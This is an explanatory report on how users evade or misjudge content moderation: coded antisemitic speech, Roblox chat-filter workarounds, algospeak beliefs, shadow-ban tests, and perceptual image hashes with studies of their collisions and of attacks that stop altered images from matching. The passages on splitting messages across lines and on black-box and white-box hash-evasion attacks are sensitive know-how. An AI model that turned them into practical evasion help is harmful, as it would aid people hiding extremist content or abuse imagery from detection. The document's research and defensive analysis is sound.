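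*Hate in Small Portions* (2026), published by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, examines antisemitism on TikTok. Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz collected 20,965 German and English posts through 34 hashtags and coded a sample of 2,446 by hand. About 3% of the sample was unambiguously antisemitic. Another 19% was ambiguous, using allusions, number codes or plays on sound that could be read as antisemitic. Many posts in the most prominent trend were jokes about a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth. Some included a number that stands for a false, far lower count of Jewish Holocaust victims.

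The ambiguous posts often reached more people. The top quarter of them each had more than about 27,000 views, compared with about 16,500 for the top quarter of explicit posts. This doesn't prove that ambiguity increased their reach, because there were only about 70 explicit posts and TikTok may already have removed the most popular ones. The percentages also don't apply to TikTok as a whole, because the researchers chose the hashtags and left out posts with 500 views or fewer.

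### Deniability, and how a code wears out

In February 2026, a local politician from Germany's far-right AfD shared a video that alluded to Hitler without naming him, repeated an old antisemitic myth about elites and included an emoji that is code for Jews. After a national outcry, she said she hadn't recognised any of it. VOX-Pol uses the case to show how a coded message can be obvious to people who know the references and deniable to everyone else. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that dog whistles and other manipulative political speech share this deniability, and that it helps explain why such speech has become more common.

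An ordinary word used as a code is hard to filter and easy to deny because most people who use it mean nothing hateful. If 99% of them are innocent, a moderator who sees the word once has little reason to disbelieve a user who claims to be one of them. Several codes in one post are harder to explain as coincidence, and Magu and colleagues found that hateful tweets often contained more than one.

A code has to spread to be useful, which makes it less secret. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examined comments on one very popular TikTok video of Elon Musk's speech on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Some users posted far-right emojis, numbers and symbols, while others explained to newcomers how to use them correctly, in comments that moderators and journalists could also read.

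*Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) followed three Swedish dog whistles from 2010 to 2024 on two discussion forums, one strongly anti-immigrant and a milder one about family life. In a survey, 900 people had replaced the expressions with words they thought meant the same. The researchers used the replacements that gave the hidden meaning, such as "deportation" for "re-migration", to measure how closely each forum's usage matched that meaning in each quarter. Changes on the more radical forum helped to predict later changes on the milder one, but not the other way round. This fits the idea that codes spread outwards from radical groups, though it can't rule out a common cause such as the news. The evidence from the milder forum is also thin, since one of the expressions appeared there only 122 times in the whole period.

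*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes how dog whistles rise and decline. A dog whistle's usefulness depends on how reliably insiders notice the hidden message, how reliably outsiders miss it, and how easily the speaker can deny it. As more outsiders learn the code, speakers who claim ignorance become less believable, and insiders have a reason to find a new code. In Austria, neo-Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite dish, on his birthday. The meaning is now so well known that a policeman received a prison sentence for doing it, according to Oxford University Press. Yet a filter that blocked pictures of egg dumplings would still mostly remove ordinary food photos.

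## How users learn, or guess, what a filter blocks

People need some idea of what a filter blocks before they can disguise a word or replace it with a code. Some chat filters reveal this immediately by masking the blocked words on screen. Creators on video platforms often learn only that a video has disappeared or that few people watched it, and have to guess why.

### When a filter shows what it blocked

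Roblox, an online gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children, screens chat messages before they appear. The software replaces text it classes as unsafe with hash marks and often leaves the rest of the message readable. A sender can see within seconds whether a message got through and roughly which words triggered the filter. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's tests learned less from each attempt because they found out only whether a whole message had passed.

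Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied how players respond to the chat filter. They recorded 336 hours of chat on public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025, and used text-recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, about 4.3%. The researchers then closely read 12,612 messages from 94 users, choosing only users with at least seven masked messages.

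These users treated the hash marks as feedback. They sent a message, saw that the filter had masked it, and sent a changed version, sometimes several times in a row. Some respelled or abbreviated a word. One player got a masked name through by rewording the sentence. Most often, users spread the blocked message over several consecutive lines. Other players read the lines together, but software that scores each line separately may find nothing wrong.

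Other users experimented openly. When the filter masked the name of another app, one user tried an abbreviation, complained in the chat about the masking, and then tried describing the name. Users seem to face very little penalty for a failed attempt. A small number of them accounted for most of the masked messages and kept chatting. Kaushik and colleagues infer from this that Roblox largely judges each message without considering the sender's record.

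The study describes how persistent users behave but can't tell us how common they are. The close reading left out anyone who gave up after one or two masked messages, and it covered fewer than one in a thousand of the recorded users. The researchers stopped when further reading turned up no new techniques. That is a sensible way to compile a catalogue, but it doesn't measure how often each technique works. They also had to infer what the hash marks concealed. Many players are still learning to write, so some apparent disguises may be ordinary misspellings.

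Seeing what a platform blocks can also persuade people to stop posting it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes an earlier study of Facebook comments. When Facebook removed a comment and notified the commenter, that person became less likely to post similar ones. When it hid a comment instead, the researchers found no significant effect. Removal and notice came together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

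Grüning and Katsaros' own trials, on the neighbourhood site Nextdoor, studied readers. In the second, Nextdoor hid nearly all offensive posts from 50,000 people, who then posted about as much offensive material as the 50,000 who could still see everything. Hiding posts silently gives evaders fewer clues, but this evidence suggests it does little to discourage offensive posting.

### Guessing from removals and low views

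Video creators usually have much less information about what a filter blocks than Roblox players do. TikTok took down several of Alex Pearlman's videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on a single day, according to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). The same videos stayed up on Instagram and YouTube. Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, couldn't work out which rule they had broken, because TikTok doesn't point to the offending sentence.

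Low views are even harder to interpret, since the video may just be dull. Many users take them as a sign of a shadow ban, in which a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without saying so. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a US survey in which a drop in engagement was the most common reason users concluded they had been shadow banned, at 44%.

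A creator can wrongly conclude from trial and error that a filter blocks a word. Suppose 30% of a creator's videos do badly whatever words they contain. If the creator changes the spelling of a word after a bad video, the next one still has a 70% chance of doing well, so in seven out of ten such cases the old spelling will seem to have been the problem. A creator who then sticks to the new spelling will never find out that the old one was safe.

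Researchers call the rules that people infer in this way folk theories. Fillies and colleagues used 70 examples of algospeak from a team that also interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022. Most of those creators believed that TikTok searches for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text. Some suspected that it also scans the soundtrack, and one sex educator whispered certain words for that reason. The creators had formed these ideas by trial and error, by reading the published rules and by watching other creators.

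Some creators had fairly good evidence of what a filter blocked. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote out the word "harassment", and the video was taken down as harassment or bullying. Partly censoring the word seemed to solve the problem. Others had much weaker evidence. One said that a video on LGBTQ+ issues reached people's feeds only on the eleventh attempt, with many words altered. Any of those changes, or none of them, could have made the difference.

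Daniel Klug, one of the researchers, told IJNet, a site for journalists, that TikTok soon learns to recognize a respelling, so people move to new codes, pictures or gestures. Many of the creators thought so too, and they may well be right, since companies do retrain their classifiers. But this belief also makes a folk theory hard to disprove, because a creator whose disguise fails can conclude that the filter has learned it. The researchers recruited all 19 creators because they used algospeak, so we can't tell from the interviews how many others used the plain words without any trouble.

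*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. About 13% reported that TikTok had removed something of theirs, and 14% believed it had suppressed something. About half of those who suspected suppression reported no removals.

People's beliefs about censorship often didn't match their own experience of it. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to think that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, yet none reported having such a post removed. Only about two dozen respondents were nonbinary, but Ungless and colleagues saw similar mismatches in other groups. People presumably also form these beliefs from what others say and what happens on other platforms.

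Marginalised users may still be right that they are treated unequally. Respondents with disabilities reported more removals than others, even after the researchers accounted for how many of them posted on controversial subjects. Black and white respondents reported removals at similar rates (11% and 12%), but a larger share of Black respondents suspected suppression (20%, compared with 13%). The survey can't show whether those suspicions were correct. It also gave a video with very few views as an example of suppression, which may have encouraged people to count their own unpopular videos as suppressed.

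### Altered captions in Chinese film videos

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured algospeak on a much larger scale, in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Creators of such videos often alter the captions but leave the narration unchanged. In one caption, the letter L replaced the second character of the word for "elf".

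Zhao used the language model GPT-4o to find likely alterations, then checked them by hand and kept 2,067 terms. About 80% of the channels had used at least one, though only 15% of the videos contained any. Words about killing were altered most often, but even they appeared in their normal form about 94% of the time.

The figures are a lower bound for these videos because Zhao counted only one kind of alteration, the replacement of Chinese characters with Latin letters. The count leaves out captions that split a word, skipped it, or used an emoji or nickname for it, as well as terms whose original Zhao couldn't identify with confidence. But the figures may overstate how common the practice is on Chinese social media generally. Zhao chose film retellings partly because they contain a lot of violence and sex, which made altered words seem especially likely.

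Chinese creators can buy software that warns them about risky words before they post. Zhao ran two of these tools on a 5% sample of the captions, after restoring the original words. Creators had altered 171 words in the sample, and the two tools together flagged only 61 of them. The tools also gave thousands of warnings about words that creators had mostly left alone. Creators and the companies selling these tools evidently disagree about what the platforms block.

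One of the tools' most common explanations was China's advertising law, which forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first". Creators altered these words more than 10,000 times, mostly in videos that advertised nothing. Douyin tells merchants to avoid such claims, but its vice president, Liang Li, has said that the restriction applies only to e-commerce and that some of the supposedly sensitive words in circulation are rumours.

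Zhao expected creators to be more careful in videos that included a paid advertisement, because they had more to lose. The opposite was true overall. After accounting for caption length and the channel's followers and likes, videos with embedded ads had an alteration rate 1.3 percentage points lower. For the most frequently altered terms, it was 3.1 points lower. The pattern varied by subject, as this comparison with other videos posted by the same channels on the same day shows:

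| Subject | Share of words altered, videos with ads | Share of words altered, same-day videos without ads |
|---|---|---|
| Poison and drugs | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Police | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Blood | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 3.0% | 2.2% |

Zhao suggests that creators with a commercial interest pay more attention to what platforms and the law explicitly warn against. That fits the higher figure for superlatives, some of which may come from the sales pitch, where the law does apply. It doesn't explain why creators were less careful about drugs and police. Sponsors may prefer readable captions, but Zhao didn't test this. Only 498 videos had embedded ads, so the differences between subjects could also partly reflect the habits of a few channels.

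Zhao concludes that creators respond more to what they believe about moderation than to what platforms actually moderate, and that they don't trust the platforms' assurances. The captions fit that explanation but can't prove it, because Zhao had no record of what Douyin blocked, and creators who post the same video on several platforms may write their captions for the strictest one.

### What the companies say

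A YouTube spokesperson told BBC News that the platform "does not have a list of banned or restricted words", and Meta and TikTok made similar statements. The companies also said they suppress posts only for breaking published rules and always notify the user when they do.

A word can count against a post even if it isn't on a list of banned words. A classifier can learn that "kill" often appears in violations and give a higher score to posts that contain it, much as early spam filters gave each word a weight. So creators who call a word "banned" may be wrong about how the software works but right that the word is risky.

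The claim about suppression also appears to conflict with the companies' policies on "borderline" content. YouTube defines this as content that comes close to breaking its rules without doing so, and Meta's definition is similar, according to *The need for greater transparency in the moderation of borderline terrorist and violent extremist content*. Platforms often show such posts to fewer people, and Grüning and Katsaros note that they typically don't tell the author. Even when rules are published, users have to guess how they will be applied, because moderators have to interpret them and may do so unevenly, as Calhoun told Yates.

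Platforms' past conduct gives users further reason for suspicion. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people they considered ugly, poor or disabled, and by LGBTQ+ users. BBC News reports that TikTok said at the time that this had been a blunt measure against bullying and was no longer in place. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) reports that Twitter, now X, denied shadow banning for years before it began to acknowledge such practices in its 2024 terms of service. Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025.

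Users have seen at least one filter block particular phrases. In 2021, the comedian Ziggi Tyler showed that TikTok's Creator Marketplace, where brands look for creators to hire, flagged "Black Lives Matter" and "Black people" in creators' profiles but accepted "white supremacist", according to Capital XTRA's *TikTok algorithm controversy*. This doesn't show that TikTok treated the same phrases this way in videos, but Black creators would understandably think it did.

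### Tests of suppression

Good evidence on whether particular words reduce a video's reach is scarce, and experts' accounts vary. The linguist Adam Aleksic, who wrote a book on algospeak, told Reuters that TikTok suppresses the word "kill". During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" because they believed platforms were hiding news of the protests, but Aleksic found no evidence of suppression in that case.

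Aleksic explained that the code word "music festival" made videos about the protests more popular because viewers enjoyed being in on the joke. These videos then did better than videos that mentioned the protests openly, which convinced people that the censorship was real. Comparing view counts would have supported the theory even if no platform had suppressed anything.

Accelerate Change, an advocacy group, concluded from an experiment before the 2022 US midterm elections that TikTok was suppressing more than 65% of views of videos about voting, according to Tubefilter (2022). The videos were nonpartisan and didn't appear to break any rule. Gizmodo reports that the group compared pairs of videos, which is better than tracking changes in a single creator's views. Still, this was one group's result from one election campaign, and TikTok's recommendation system may have changed a lot since.

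Ibrahim and Girmay ran a much larger test in April 2026. They followed 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political issues and recorded each video's views every hour, which gave them 556,946 observations. When they compared the observations directly, one side appeared to get significantly less reach, and the odds of so large a gap arising by chance seemed to be less than 1 in 10^140.

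That figure is meaningless, because the hourly counts for a video aren't independent. Each is the previous count plus a few new views, yet the calculation treated about 8,300 counts from each of the 67 accounts as separate evidence, or about half a million in all. The accounts that seemed suppressed also had more followers than those on the other side, which lowers views per follower, and on the Israel/Palestine issue they posted mostly in Arabic. When Ibrahim and Girmay calculated one figure for each account, the gap disappeared.

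The study could rule out only moderate or large suppression, and it had too few videos on immigration enforcement to support any conclusion about that issue. It also compared political positions, so the result doesn't settle whether a video that says "kill" reaches fewer people than one that says "unalive". If creators had already replaced the words that reduce reach, their accounts would show no gap in reach either. A better way to test a single word would be to post otherwise identical videos with and without it, from many accounts and in random order.

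The evidence for real enforcement is strongest where creators can point to removals. Deutsche Welle's staff, for example, say that TikTok flags some of their videos almost immediately. People avoid a much larger set of words because of low views or something they heard, and for those words, users' belief that they are filtered is a better-supported explanation than actual filtering. BBC News adds that if TikTok wanted to limit videos about murder, it could have suppressed "unalive" by now. Enforcement also encourages such beliefs, since a few unexplained removals are enough to make people wary of many other words.

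### What false beliefs cost

Creators who alter words unnecessarily lose some of their audience. Heavier alteration makes the original words harder to recover, as Fillies and colleagues found with language models. Pearlman began calling Epstein "the Island Man" and acknowledged that many viewers wouldn't know who that was. Evie Plumb, a sex educator who lost her TikTok account after repeated flags, told IJNet that censored words can exclude people with learning disabilities. According to BBC News, some creators go further and avoid whole subjects.

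The habit also spreads to places without a filter. In 2024, a Seattle museum display said that the musician Kurt Cobain had "unalived himself", and schoolchildren have used the word in essays on *Hamlet*, Aleksic told Illinois Public Media. Zhao argues that when creators collectively alter words, they reinforce restrictive norms, even if no platform enforces them. Newcomers see others avoiding a word and reasonably conclude that it is risky to use.

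Needless algospeak also makes moderation harder. When film reviewers and sex educators disguise more words as a precaution, a filter for disguised words will wrongly remove more of their videos. Those removals will give other creators a real reason to keep disguising words.

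## How perceptual hashes recognise known images, and where they fail

People still recognise a photograph after someone has shrunk it, compressed it or put a logo on it, so altering a picture is less likely to lose an audience than disguising a word, which some readers may not understand. A platform with a list of known illegal images needs software that recognises these altered copies too. Perceptual hashes can do this for many everyday changes, but they sometimes match photographs of completely different people. Researchers disagree about how easily someone could alter an image on purpose to stop it matching.

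### From a picture to a fingerprint

Programmers often use a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, to check whether two files are identical. The hash turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single pixel changes the string completely, so this method can't match an image to a copy that an app has compressed. A perceptual hash changes only gradually as the picture changes.

Most perceptual hashing software converts the picture to a standard size and format, measures some of its features and reduces the measurements to a short fingerprint. It then compares this fingerprint with those on a list of known images. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) divides the designs into those that split the image into squares, those that describe it as waves and those that use machine learning.

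PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, reduces an image to a fingerprint of 256 bits. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022) outline the steps in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*. The software removes the colour and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 points. A discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, then expresses these points as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine detail. The software keeps 256 values for the broad patterns and turns each into a 1 if it is above their median, or a 0 if not. Resizing and compression mostly affect fine detail, so they change few of these bits.

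PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid, produces a hash of 144 numbers (1,152 bits). It uses conventional image processing, but Microsoft has never published the exact steps.

Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, uses a neural network to turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. The software treats this list as a point in a space with many dimensions. It then divides the space with flat boundaries called hyperplanes, as *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains. Each of NeuralHash's 96 bits records which side of one boundary the point is on. Similar pictures should produce nearby points, which will be on the same side of most boundaries.

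### Choosing a match threshold

To compare two strings of bits, software usually counts the positions at which they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. Real fingerprints are much longer, but eight bits are enough for an example:

| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 10110010 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 10010011 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 01100111 | 5 |

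The match threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match. With a threshold of 2, the software matches the copy and ignores the unrelated picture. At 1 it would miss the copy, and at 5 it would wrongly flag the unrelated picture.

PhotoDNA's fingerprints consist of larger numbers, so the size of each difference matters as well. Researchers often use the Euclidean distance:

distance = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²]

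If two fingerprints differed in only two numbers, one by 3 and the other by 4, the distance would be √(9 + 16) = 5. Microsoft hasn't disclosed which distance or threshold it uses. Earlier research on PhotoDNA recommended a threshold between 150 and 175.

*MONET* (2026) describes a large collection of images for training AI models, from which more than 21 million duplicates were removed using pHash, a 64-bit hash that inspired PDQ. Pictures at a distance of 2 were visually identical copies, and a threshold of 4 also caught copies with slightly different resolution or colour. But pHash can wrongly match different images with similar layouts, such as two pictures that each show an object in the middle of a white background.

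Loosening the threshold can greatly increase the number of wrongful flags. Jain and colleagues estimated the effect on WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, if software compared every image with a list of 100,000 using PDQ:

| Match threshold (bits out of 256) | Wrongful flags per day |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5 million |
| 70 | 7 million |
| 85 | 135 million |
| 90 | 1.6 billion |

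Raising the threshold from 30 to 70 adds relatively few wrongful flags, but raising it from 70 to 90 multiplies them by more than 200. The estimate of 5 million may be too high, because Jain and colleagues assumed that their test collection contained no duplicates. Four of the five hashes they tested gave about the same figure at their lowest thresholds, which real duplicates would explain.

### Different faces with matching fingerprints

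The published error rates for deployed hashes are very low. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. A 2023 European Commission report gives PhotoDNA's rate as at most 1 in 50 billion. That figure goes back to Farid's 2019 testimony, which doesn't include the calculation. Outside researchers had done little to check such claims, and McKeown and Buchanan (2023), who tested PDQ and NeuralHash on about a million images, noted how few public evaluations there were.

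Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, computed NeuralHash and PhotoDNA fingerprints for 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They looked for collisions, meaning pictures that look different but have matching fingerprints. They didn't alter any photographs to cause a match. NeuralHash fingerprints had to be identical to count as a match, while PhotoDNA fingerprints only had to be within the match threshold. They checked the matches by eye and excluded unclear cases.

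| | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between different faces | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Equivalent number of independent bits | 30.7 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| Missed matches | 64.7% | 24.1% | 17.8% |

An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first collision, meaning two different images with the same hash, after about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) images. NeuralHash produced its first after about 70,000 faces. Earlier research had found no PhotoDNA collisions below a distance of 200, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one at 144. Neither NeuralHash nor PhotoDNA produced any collisions in a separate set of pictures without people.

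To see why faces cause trouble, consider a single bit that is 1 for a share p of all pictures. The chance that two pictures agree on that bit is:

p² + (1 − p)²

If a bit is 1 in half of all images, two random images have a 50% chance of matching on it. If it is 1 in 80% of images, that chance rises to 68%, so the bit is less useful for telling pictures apart. If the bits are independent, multiplying these chances across all of them gives the probability that two images will have the same hash, which is called a collision. In clear photographs of faces, 30 of NeuralHash's 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. That alone would reduce the number of images expected before the first collision from 281 trillion to about 12 trillion.

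The bits also weren't independent, which must account for most of the remaining gap. Two unrelated bits should agree about half the time, but about 14% of pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, so knowing some bits made it easier to predict others. Many of the bits probably describe the basic layout that faces share.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated how many independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, would have produced as many collisions as each hash did. NeuralHash's 96 bits were equivalent to about 31 such bits, and PhotoDNA's 1,152 were equivalent to about 34 at the stricter threshold and 29 at the looser one. The figure of 34 is very rough because it rests on a single collision. PhotoDNA's figures are also low partly because it tolerates differences between fingerprints, and a looser threshold produces more collisions however long the fingerprint is.

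Blurring the photographs caused more collisions, in which different faces share a NeuralHash fingerprint. With heavy blur, 588 images collided with a different face, compared with 24 of the clear ones. A new version of NeuralHash, which Apple began shipping around the end of 2023, produced the same number of collisions for clear faces and more for blurred ones.

### From collisions to wrongful flags

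The number of equivalent bits makes it possible to estimate collisions in larger collections. If N photographs have fingerprints of n independent bits, the share that match at least one other photograph is:

share = 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(N − 1)

For NeuralHash and clear faces, n is 30.7, so 2ⁿ is about 1.74 billion. When N is much smaller than that, the share is close to N/2ⁿ. For one million photographs, the share is 1 million ÷ 1.74 billion, or about 0.06%, so roughly 570 of them would have the same fingerprint as a different face.

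That is not the share of uploads that a platform would wrongly flag, because the calculation compares every photograph with all the others in the collection, whereas a platform compares each upload with a blocklist. If the blocklist contained 100,000 clear photographs of faces, each upload would have a tenth as many chances to match, and about 0.006% of face photographs would match wrongly. More uploads would increase the number of wrongful flags but not the share. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that about 5.5% of photographs would collide in a set of 100 million, but a platform would need a blocklist of 100 million images to reach that rate.

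Some blocklists are long, however. Jain and colleagues cite a size of 47.2 million images for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's database. If the whole list and all the uploads were clear photographs of faces, about 2.7% of uploads would match something on the list under NeuralHash, and about 0.24% would under PhotoDNA at the stricter threshold.

Whether the claim of 1 in 50 billion holds depends on whether it refers to comparisons between two images or to individual images checked against a blocklist. The 202,599 faces form about 20.5 billion pairs, and PhotoDNA matched only one pair of different faces at a threshold of 150. If the claim is about comparisons, one match is too few to refute it at that threshold, though the 32 matches at 175 would be enough. But in 2008, Microsoft, Farid and the National Center required that PhotoDNA misclassify no more than one image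 in 50 billion. If the claim means that, these results contradict it for faces, even with a blocklist of a few hundred images.

A wrongful match also doesn't necessarily lead to an accusation. Apple's engineers said that its system would act only once an account had around 30 matches, and that further checks might follow. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy, though NeuralHash is still on its devices for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends that people review matches.

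Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results, acknowledged the problems and told the researchers it was looking for solutions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also confirmed that their PhotoDNA results apply to the version in use, and they are discussing the problems with Microsoft. The measurements are therefore reliable for these photographs, but it is much less clear how well they apply to illegal material.

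Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold child abuse imagery for help with tests on it, but had received no positive reply by the time they submitted the paper. The researchers chose faces because such imagery often contains them. The celebrity photographs are mostly frontal portraits with little background, and more than 70% show white people. The researchers acknowledge that this narrow range may affect the collision rate and that real abuse imagery may produce fewer errors. Pictures without people produced no collisions, which also suggests that the rate depends heavily on what a picture shows.

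They argue that Meta's experience supports their estimates, because Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024. But Meta's figure is probably a share of the content it acted on, while the collision estimates are shares of all the photographs in a collection. If so, the comparison is weak.

### What counts as a missed match

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's conclusion that both hashes miss more than 20% of matches needs some qualification. They identified at least 4,629 images in the celebrity collection that they thought should match another one, and calculated:

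missed matches = (4,629 − matches found) ÷ 4,629

These 4,629 include exact duplicates, versions with a different colour filter and separate photographs of the same person in a very similar pose. A platform looking for copies of one illegal image wouldn't necessarily expect the software to find a different photograph taken a moment later, even if a person might call the two the same picture. The study doesn't give separate miss rates for duplicates and similar poses, so we can't tell how many of the misses were real copies.

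The criterion for NeuralHash was also stricter than Apple's. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical fingerprints, although Apple's documents indicate that its system also considered close ones. They acknowledge that including close fingerprints would probably reduce the misses, but would also increase the collisions. The 64.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many copies Apple's system would have missed. (The paper's own counts give a slightly higher figure, about 66%.)

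PhotoDNA's results are more informative because they allow for small differences. It missed 24.1% at the stricter threshold of 150 and 17.8% at the looser threshold of 175. Both are far worse than the 1% that earlier research had suggested for thresholds in this range. The looser threshold found 294 more matches and added 31 collisions.

### The dispute over deliberate changes

None of these errors required anyone to tamper with an image. Jain and colleagues studied whether someone could prevent a match by altering an image so slightly that it still looked much the same. They were considering client-side scanning, in which software checks images on a user's phone before an app encrypts them. Governments and companies have proposed this to find illegal images in private messages.

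Jain and colleagues assumed that an attacker could compute the fingerprints of as many trial images as they liked, and knew the match threshold but not how the hash worked. Researchers call this a black-box test. They tested PDQ and four simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. They attacked 10,000 images for each hash and succeeded every time at every threshold, except for one image with one of the simpler hashes. Their headline figure of more than 99.9% comes from these results.

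Some obvious defences didn't solve the problem. Adding altered images to a platform's list would not reliably catch new alterations, because repeated attacks on the same image produced widely different fingerprints. Loosening the threshold would wrongly flag more than a billion images a day with PDQ and some of the other hashes. Waiting for several matches before flagging a user did little to separate innocent users from those sharing altered illegal images, because in a simple model both kinds of image were about equally likely to match.

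Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested the three deployed hashes on 100 images and found "notable robustness". They allowed about 5,000 trials per image, compared with up to 8 million in the earlier study, and rejected images with too much distortion. They also counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the fingerprint. The table gives the success rate of the best attack they tried, along with their results for less demanding definitions of success:

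| Hash | At least 10% of the fingerprint changed | At least 20% changed | At least 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Even by Madden and colleagues' strictest definition, their conclusion doesn't fit PhotoDNA. For the other two hashes, it depends heavily on requiring an attack to change 30% of the fingerprint. They chose this figure because most pairs of unrelated images differ by more than that. But to evade a filter, an altered image only has to fall outside the match threshold. Jain and colleagues considered PDQ thresholds of 30 and 70 bits typical, which are about 12% and 27% of its 256 bits. If a platform used the 30-bit threshold, many of the attacks that Madden and colleagues counted as failures would have succeeded.

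The number of trials also made a large difference. The earlier attack on PDQ would still have succeeded 73% of the time under a similar limit on distortion and the 30% requirement, according to Madden and colleagues' comparison. Their own best attack, which used far fewer trials, succeeded 1% of the time. The two studies used different methods, so the number of trials may not explain the whole gap. Still, the studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. An attacker with a lot of feedback can usually evade these hashes, but PDQ is much harder to evade when feedback is limited.

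How much feedback an attacker gets depends on where the hash runs. If it runs on a phone, the owner may be able to test it privately. If it runs only on a platform's servers, users learn little more than whether an upload stayed up, and a failed attempt with an illegal image could be reported to the authorities. Madden and colleagues ran the hashes on their own computers and said they limited trials to 5,000 because the software was slow, so the limit isn't based on any platform's practice.

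They also proposed changing some bits of each fingerprint at random, so that attackers couldn't rely on the feedback. Changing a tenth of the bits reduced the best attack's success rate on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But by the 10% definition of success, attacks on PhotoDNA still worked every time. Random changes would also make ordinary copies harder to match, because changing a tenth of PDQ's bits would put even an exact copy about 26 bits away from the original fingerprint, close to a 30-bit threshold.

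An attacker who understands a hash's design has a further advantage. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) analyses PhotoDNA with that knowledge. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the paper's attacks work on the deployed version.

### Hashes designed to resist tampering

Longer fingerprints might tell images apart better, but they would reveal more about the pictures, which matters if the software checks private photographs. Several recent projects instead try to make the fingerprint, or the comparison, harder to disrupt.

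Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, trained neural networks to imitate existing hashes while resisting small changes to images. During training, they penalised a network if a change could move an image's fingerprint too far or bring two different images' fingerprints too close together. Their software calculated a limit on the effect of every possible change up to a certain size, rather than only testing particular attacks, so they could prove that some attacks can't work.

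For a network that imitated PhotoDNA, they proved that changing each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range could not stop any of the test photographs, which were only 64 × 64 pixels, from matching. Their proof about collisions used a network that imitated PDQ and even simpler images, handwritten digits, and it ruled out collisions for about 95% of them. In the researchers' tests, the system also distinguished ordinary edited copies from unrelated images better than PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash did.

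Later tests in *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) were less favourable. The PDQ version matched every pair of unrelated images they tried. Yang and colleagues had tested their PDQ version on handwritten digits, and a network trained on digits may be unable to tell photographs apart. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, almost every upload would match something on a list of 100 images. Attackers who knew the design evaded each version more than 94% of the time, although none of the black-box attacks succeeded.

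Other designs have had mixed results. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes DINOHash, which uses a neural network trained to withstand deliberate changes. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, attackers who knew the design succeeded every time, but black-box attacks succeeded only 15.6% of the time. Jiang, Sun and colleagues propose RD-PHash, which strengthens hashes of the same general type as PDQ. According to their slides, *RD-PHash*, it did better than CertPHash in their tests, but they hadn't yet proved any guarantee or extended it to neural hashes.

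Sun and colleagues also developed DualShield, which adds protection to an existing neural hash without retraining it. When comparing two images, the software adds random noise to both, repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority verdict. This is called smoothing. The platform can also make a barely visible change to an image before publishing it, chosen so that later copies will be harder to disguise. This is called hardening. Averaged over eight hashes, attacks succeeded this often:

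| Protection | Attacker knows the hash and the defence | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

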